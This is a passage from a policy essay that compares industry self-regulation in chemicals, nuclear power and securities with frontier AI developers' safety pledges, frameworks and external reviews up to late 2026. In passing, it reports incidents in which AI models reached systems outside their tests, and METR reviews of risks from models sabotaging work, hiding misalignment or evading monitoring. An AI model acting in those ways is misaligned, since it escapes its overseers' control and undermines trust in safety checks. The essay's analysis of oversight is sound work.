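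Devanney treats INPO as proof of what an industry can do without the state, but King and Lenox give the state a larger role. Drawing on the work of the political scientist Joseph Rees, they describe the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to show the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Although this happened only twice, every other operator would have known that it could happen to them. The evidence favors King and Lenox here, although the regulator's power does not explain why the operators chose such demanding inspections.

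Rees gives the fullest account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other*, and his publisher's summary refers to the "surprising success of self-regulation". INPO's effect is much harder to measure than Responsible Care's, because INPO inspected every US plant and left no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is typical of concentrated industries, where almost all firms adopt a programme at the same time. Nuclear safety may well have improved after 1979 for several reasons, and nobody can say how much INPO contributed.

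Some of the praise also comes from the people who ran INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis and another INPO leader explained the model to the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, was interested in a similar body for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

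### Securities

American stock traders were writing rules for themselves in the 1790s. After the crash of 1929, Congress created a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. *Our History*, published by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), traces FINRA back to the association that registered under this act in 1939 and could censure, fine and expel its members.

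FINRA dates from July 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* says the exchange's for-profit ownership had made it possible for leading firms to influence their regulators. FINRA is a non-profit, but it still regulates its own member firms.

US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels usually has to leave the business. FINRA expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 individuals between 2020 and 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. The chemical association also had a policy of expelling members, but an expelled company could have kept making chemicals.

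In 2025, FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions, 22% fewer than the year before, according to a law firm's count cited by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Total fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* attributes the increase to a single $26 million fine against the broker Robinhood. These numbers show that FINRA uses its powers, but not that it makes investors safer. Fewer cases could mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA was less strict. As with INPO, there is no similar group of firms outside the system to compare with.

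### Promises made to avoid a law

Economists have tested Responsible Care more thoroughly than most voluntary programmes. In *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Coglianese and Borck (2009) review research on programmes set up by industries, governments and campaign groups, and ask what each achieved and how it compared with mandatory rules. The data to answer these questions often do not exist. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency never collected data on emissions trends among companies outside its Performance Track programme. Coglianese says in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the agency could therefore never show that members did anything they would not have done anyway. Where researchers do have data, their findings conflict. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that find voluntary programmes quite effective and others that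 find them useless or worse.

Researchers have a clearer idea of why companies start such programmes. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model companies that restrain themselves to stop the public from seeking a law. To get a law passed, people have to inform themselves, organize and lobby. If companies voluntarily provide part of what the law would bring, the rest may not be worth that effort.

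Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 6. The public would campaign and end up with 4. If companies first take voluntary measures worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The public then does not campaign and has 5, slightly more than before, and the companies avoid half of what the law would have demanded. If the campaign cost 9, measures worth just over 1 would be enough to prevent it. If it cost 11, the public would not campaign anyway, so the companies would have no reason to offer anything.

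So the weaker the threat of a law, the less companies need to promise. Maxwell and colleagues find some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They use membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and find that firms cut their releases more where membership was higher.

The threat of legislation seems to do more to make companies promise things than to make them keep their promises. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. The threat made the companies willing to regulate themselves, but it faded once the agreements had averted legislation. The companies then carried out their promises under weak pressure from government, and how well each industry performed depended on its market incentives.

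For AI, this means that a lack of regulation may not always make promises weak, since companies may make stronger promises when they expect a law than when they don't. It also means that a company's promises are least reliable just after they have succeeded in preventing a law.

### The conditions for success

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says effective programmes rely on outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and some way of revising the rules. Experience in the three industries suggests a slightly longer list. The table describes Responsible Care before outside certification.

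| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Securities | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duties | Procedures, no emissions targets | Standards that inspectors can grade | Rules of conduct, some of them broad | A few; developers write most of their own |
| Outside inspection | None | INPO and the public regulator | FINRA and the SEC | Partial |
| Expulsion or fines | Expulsion possible, never used | Loss of insurance; shutdown | Fines, bans, expulsion | Fines by governments only |
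| Shared exposure to one member's accident | Reputation | Reputation and money | Limited | Reputation |
| Credible regulator in the background | None enforcing the codes | Yes | Yes | In the EU; weaker elsewhere |

Some duties on AI developers are specific, such as the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the most important ones are not. Developers choose their own capability thresholds and largely decide what counts as reaching them, much as chemical companies chose their own targets.

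Outside inspection is growing, through the European Commission's powers, voluntary government testing and the yearly audits coming in Illinois. But the results of certification in the chemical industry suggest that an auditor who checks an AI developer against a framework the developer wrote may find full compliance and change very little.

No AI industry body can fine a developer or put it out of business, so for now only public authorities can impose penalties. Some people want to create an industry body with these powers, modeled on FINRA, but expulsion would matter only if developers depended on membership much as brokers do.

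AI developers share a reputation, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. Chemical companies were in the same position after Bhopal. King and Lenox think this kind of shared interest is weaker than it looks, because a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of what its members do. Nuclear operators also stood to lose money. According to King and Lenox, government regulation had reduced competition between them, which must have made it easier to share knowledge and criticize each other. AI developers compete hard, and if one has a minor accident, its customers might simply move to another.

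AI developers that sell in Europe have a regulator backing their safety commitments, but its powers cover only the European market, whereas the nuclear regulator could shut down the plant itself.

### How far the comparison holds

Frontier AI developers should find it easier to regulate themselves because there are few of them. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the common good to bear more than their share of the cost. Only about a tenth of the chemical firms in their study belonged to Responsible Care, while most of the leading AI developers already publish safety frameworks. In this respect, AI looks more like nuclear power than the chemical industry. But King and Lenox also note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, which would apply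 to AI developers too.

The speed of change is a bigger problem. Nuclear inspectors return to plants that run for decades, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months, so a precise duty can quickly go out of date. Research is also slow. King and Lenox published their results eleven years after Responsible Care began, and the study of certification and emissions came out fourteen years after certification became compulsory.

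AI also has no measure of harm like the emissions register. Even with ten years of reports on 246 chemicals, King and Lenox had to choose among toxicity scales that sometimes agreed poorly, though using one of the alternatives did not change their findings. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a year without one is little evidence that a developer was careful. The incident reports that American states are starting to require could become a crude substitute, but they will include only what developers notice and classify as serious.

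## What the companies have promised in writing

The chemical industry's codes listed procedures and left each company to set its own targets. AI developers have published most of their safety promises, so anyone can check whether they share that weakness. Some of these promises are joint pledges to a government, and others are in the safety frameworks that each company writes for itself.

### Pledges made to governments

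In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists eight obligations. One is to red-team their models, which means having people deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and to let outsiders do some of that work.

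The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits the promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so those promises applied to no model on the market when the companies signed. The companies also presented the commitments as a stopgap, intended to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

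That line doesn't specify whose regulations count. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, but the EU and California now have rules on some of the same issues, so a company could argue that its 2023 promises have already lapsed. The line also complicates the claim that missing regulation weakens promises, because it keeps these promises in force only while there is no such law.

Sixteen companies, including Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China, went further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep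 the risks below those thresholds.

No other pledge to a government contains a promise that strong, but it depends at every step on the company's own judgment. The company sets the thresholds with input from others, such as its home government. It then tests the model and may continue only if it judges that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". It can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in outside checks, so a company that involves none of them can keep that promise by saying so.

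President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of models before release, but the details are secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the R Street Institute to Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework behind the order. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

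Secrecy alone does not make the arrangement worthless, since INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, also kept its inspection results private. But the nuclear regulator could close a plant, while the agencies that review AI models under this order cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### The accord of September 2026

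On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short safety pledge at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

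The accord and the Joint Commitment are the same document. Accounts of each give the same date, six signatories and four main provisions. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) linked the deadlines the companies agreed on in December to the accord, while *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) linked the same deadlines to the Joint Commitment.

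The idea came from Meta. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation that the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and government officials reportedly helped shape it. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed it.

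The accord sets out four layers of control:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into systems on their own.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
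3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

According to Mascellino, the wording is that companies "should" establish these layers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses "must" and "mandates", but those are the reporter's words. The signatories committed to the measures, so a company that never hired an auditor would have broken its promise. But because of the word "should", the company could argue that it had accepted a goal and was still working toward it.

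The auditor's task is a bigger weakness. Under the accord, as quoted by the Free Press Journal, the auditor checks "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a condition for stopping. A company could therefore pass its audit and release a model that the auditor considered dangerous. Certification in the chemical industry had a similar limit.

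The signatories also agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. In 2023, companies had written as though a law was coming, but by 2026 they wrote of one only as a possibility. This fits the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies offer less when the threat of a law is weaker. Duball reports that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The model explains less well why the companies signed anything, but they were under pressure from a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems.

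Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

Outside opinion was divided too. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that such an accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The record of the three older industries favors the Atlantic Council's view.

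The government has since put some pressure on the signatories. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that a new task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to study how the government should handle AI. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

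In December the six companies agreed to their first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them also falls a month before the deadline for setting the standards, so an auditor may start with little to audit against.

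LaCasse describes these deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Because no public authority can penalize a company for missing them or order it to comply, the deadlines are still voluntary commitments, although they are much easier to check than the accord itself.

In the same week, several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. King Charles had convened the talks, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the text. LaCasse reports ten principles, including that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans should stay in control. These are values more than duties, so it would be hard to prove whether a developer had kept them.

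| Pledge | Signatories | Precision | Outside checking | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Seven US companies | Eight obligations, no danger thresholds | Outside red-teaming | Text public; companies report models' abilities and limits | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first, from several countries | Thresholds and a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds | Companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Safety framework, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details | None |
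| US review framework, June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Unknown to the public | Federal agencies, before release | Confidential | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six US companies | Four layers of control, with deadlines added later | Auditor that the company hires | Text public; reports go to the board | None |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | Several, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten broad principles | None reported | Principles public | None reported |

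The pledges have not become steadily weaker or stronger over time. The Seoul text has the strictest terms on when to stop, and the accord has the strictest terms on outside auditors. No group of companies has signed a pledge that combines the two, which would let an auditor check whether a company had crossed a threshold and stopped.

### What the safety frameworks have in common

Companies have more room to be specific in their own frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted how many included each of nine elements.

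| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
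| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies have a way to change their frameworks, but four of them (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) set no conditions for halting development. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Their frameworks do include safeguards for released models, and three of the four set conditions for halting deployment.

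METR's count records whether a framework contains an element, but not how firm the wording is. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Amazon wrote that its development team would apply "appropriate safeguards", without specifying which safeguards would qualify. xAI described procedures that it "may utilize", so it could use none of them without contradicting its text.

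The companies also compare their models with different baselines, which can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a new model helps a novice make a known biological weapon, but a rival's model already gives the same help. OpenAI compares the help with the tools available in 2021, so its model would cross the threshold despite the rival's. Google DeepMind likewise uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so Meta could argue that its model adds nothing unique because the rival's is already out.

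If every developer measured danger in Meta's way, the first to release a dangerous model would loosen the standard for all the others. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it becomes harder to apply as conditions move further from those it describes. The choice of baseline is easy to miss in the definition of a threshold, yet it can have a similar effect to a competitor clause even when the definition doesn't mention competitors.

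Some of this vagueness is understandable. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is still young and because such thresholds give it flexibility. Still, the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a stricter standard than several companies had offered. It calls for "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

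### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR analyzed. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 is the fifth in under five months. A table in it lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic had previously promised to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did, but it now writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

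For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's promises are close to the recommended standard. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security. It expects to meet the standard but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic's recommendations to developers and its own promises are further apart for models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even skilled and wealthy attackers could not reliably get around the filters or steal the model. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

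The companies differ most on AI that automates research. Anthropic's threshold is unusually exact and can be reached in two ways. Either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or AI progress could run at twice its normal rate, probably because of automation. If the effective scale of AI training grew ninefold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled rate.

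Anthropic recommends that developers who reach that threshold show that even the most capable states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, tests of how its models behave, and published reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. These measures would be valuable, but Anthropic could complete all of them without achieving the results it recommends, because a foreign government could still be able to steal its model.

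King and Lenox found the same weakness in the chemical codes, although Anthropic is more open about it. It publishes the standard it thinks the risk requires beside the one it is prepared to promise. It also says it cannot yet specify which tests or safeguards will be needed. That is a reason to keep promises about future safeguards vague, but not to make firm promises depend on what competitors do.

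### Clauses about competitors

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still commits to staying in line with the recommended standard "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written about what they might do if their rivals were less careful. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the frameworks the other two published in 2025.

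| Developer | Where it starts | What rivals can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own plan, which can be weaker than its recommendations | It moves up to the recommendations | It is confident that other relevant developers follow them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its full safeguards | It may lower them | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards; OpenAI confirms this, announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival |
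| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its protocols, some of them framed as recommendations for the industry | It may not adopt some of them | Whether others adopt similar protocols |

These clauses differ most when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is usually the case. OpenAI's full safeguards then remain in force, because they apply until OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has dropped its own. Anthropic's recommended standard does not yet apply, because Anthropic must first be confident that its rivals have adopted it.

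OpenAI's clause also limits how far a race could go. If every developer had it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, because each would need a less careful rival to justify the change. The clause can still fail if one developer has no such clause, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met its own conditions.

Companies have sensible reasons to make conditional promises. Better security at one company protects the public very little if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a rival. A pause by one company does little good if others build the same model a few months later. Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" then, and that careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that says what it cannot do alone also misleads people less than one that makes an unconditional promise it expects to break.

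Conditional promises also did well in the model by Han and colleagues, but that result depended on someone punishing cheats. Nobody outside Anthropic decides whether it can be confident in its rivals, or penalizes it for taking too long to decide that it can. Whether Google DeepMind adopts some safeguards may in turn depend on what others adopt. Each company could therefore wait indefinitely for the other without breaking any promise.

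Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It removed the unconditional promise because it expected pressure. A critic could fairly say that the company released itself from the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and protecting its position in the market.

Anthropic can be honest about its reasons and still have released itself from some of its promises. It kept the promises that do some good whatever its rivals do, such as publishing risk reports, and added conditions to those whose value depends more on what other developers do. A sincere company would divide its promises in roughly this way. But the conditional promises will probably constrain Anthropic very little until someone can verify what the other developers are doing.

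Anthropic blames the lack of common rules. It writes that the best way to implement its recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and that countries should harmonize their rules "to avoid a race to the bottom". This is among the most direct written support for the claim that missing regulation affects safety commitments, though it comes from a company explaining why it promised less. OpenAI wrote its clause under the same lack of global rules but started from the opposite default. The lack of rules may make a competitor clause attractive, but companies still choose how far the clause releases them from their commitments.

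### From wording to conduct

The wording of a framework matters more once a law requires the company to follow it, as California's does. Such a law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to write commitments with "may" instead of "will". Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy, so the promises a regulator can enforce may not be the ones the public knows best.

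Even a precise written commitment doesn't show that a company follows it. Mascellino reports that before the September accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests. All three already had frameworks that covered cyberattacks, but mostly ones that people might use a model to carry out. The frameworks alone can't show whether the companies ignored their own rules or followed rules that didn't cover this danger.

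Promises with dates are easier to check. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France. In December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included ten of the original sixteen companies, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

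## Reviews of whether companies kept their promises

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but checking whether it guards its model weights or tests its models as promised is much harder, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Researchers have mostly relied on what companies chose to publish, and in a few cases on confidential material a company agreed to share.

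### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. These were the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. They then searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, and noted a source and a quotation for each score. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about one in four, often because the commitment was ambiguous. The whole team then decided the disputed scores.

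One indicator is whether a company limits access to its model weights to people whose jobs require it. OpenAI and Microsoft each earned the point because they described secure research environments with access controls. Adobe got 0 because the team found no relevant evidence. Anthropic also got 0 because its policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to the weights. Adding a sentence about that restriction could have raised Anthropic's total from 80% to 83%, the same as OpenAI's.

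A zero therefore means that the team found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe may have had no such limits, or it may never have written about them. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and some details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

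OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was just over half, or 49% if each of the eight commitments counts equally. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Those figures include a zero for Palantir, but the paper's detailed scores give it full marks, which would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest of the eight commitments, and leave ten companies at zero.

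Some of the points are also too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images. Companies that don't make models that generate audio or images got these points automatically, and Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

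The results on public reporting are easier to interpret because the companies had promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations, and five published red-teaming results. Some of the zero scores may be excusable, since several signatories hardly develop their own models and the promises did not cover every model. Still, a company can publish the tests it has run even though the science of measuring risk is immature.

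Companies tend to judge themselves more kindly than researchers do. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its reward program for people who report security flaws but did not say that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies, but they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic complied.

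### Missed deadlines and late reports

The promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 is much easier to check. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Even companies that published on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague risk thresholds, so a low grade could reflect a poor framework or a missing one.

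xAI had only a draft in an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the list of published frameworks. Six of the 16 signatories were still missing from the list in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Some may have felt that the promise no longer applied to them because they were not building frontier models. That is harder to argue for Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), whose main business is developing AI models.

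Immature science is also a weak excuse for missing a publication date. The lack of a penalty is a more plausible reason that six companies missed it, although it doesn't explain why the other ten published.

Google was also late with a safety report for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave the public access to the model in March 2025 and published a short report, called a model card, in April. Google replied to critics that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish the documentation once the model was generally available. The delay was only a few weeks, but people were already using the model. A reporting duty is much weaker if a company can avoid it by calling a release experimental.

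In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse that outsiders would probably never have discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left the filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Whether or not this broke the exact wording of a commitment, a study of public documents in the months before the disclosure would have given Anthropic credit for its filters. Such disclosures also make a company look worse than a rival that had the same problem and kept quiet.

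### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades from July 2026 and from the previous edition in December 2025, along with the July grades in two of the areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

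| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

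Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause on their own if they came close to certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

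That may be right, but the index grades companies on its reviewers' own view of responsible conduct, which includes matters such as military work, rather than on whether they keep their promises. A company that promised almost nothing could keep its word and still fail. DeepSeek received an F but was not an original signatory of the White House or Seoul commitments, so the grade is not evidence that it broke them. The grades for safety frameworks also partly reflect how good a policy is, not only whether the company follows it.

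The index can include some information that Wang and colleagues could not get, because companies can use its survey to explain practices they have not published. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. But companies choose what to reveal in their answers, and the reviewers cannot inspect their systems to check whether those answers are true.

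The Future of Life Institute hopes publishing comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies. Grades fell between the two editions, which suggests the pressure is not very strong, although they might have fallen further without it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, which has seen evidence from Anthropic that is not public, reviewed parts of these arguments at least four times in 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low, but it had serious doubts about how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

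In March, METR (2026) reviewed the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the same model would not cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and question framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

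The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on a chain of eight claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm a misaligned model might attempt.

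Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

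METR's agreement, published in October, applied to the models Anthropic had in July. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that agreement becomes less reassuring with every new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to publish may still hesitate to criticize it, but the language of this review makes that seem unlikely here.

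METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters because a safety framework can only work if the company notices when it has reached a threshold.

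A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), helps explain why. Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it. The public cannot do any better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

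The uncertainty suggests that immature science is part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk about auditing companies, because they don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. The redactions have more to do with competition. A company that lets an evaluator in still has a commercial reason to hide what the evaluator saw, and it would have that reason even if a law bound every developer equally.

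Anthropic did fairly well on procedure. It published its risk reports and let an outside group, METR, criticize them, which most developers have not done to the same extent. METR argues that the reports don't establish the conclusions Anthropic draws from them. Anthropic would still get full marks on a yes-or-no indicator for "publishes a risk report", despite this criticism.

### Who signs and who scores well

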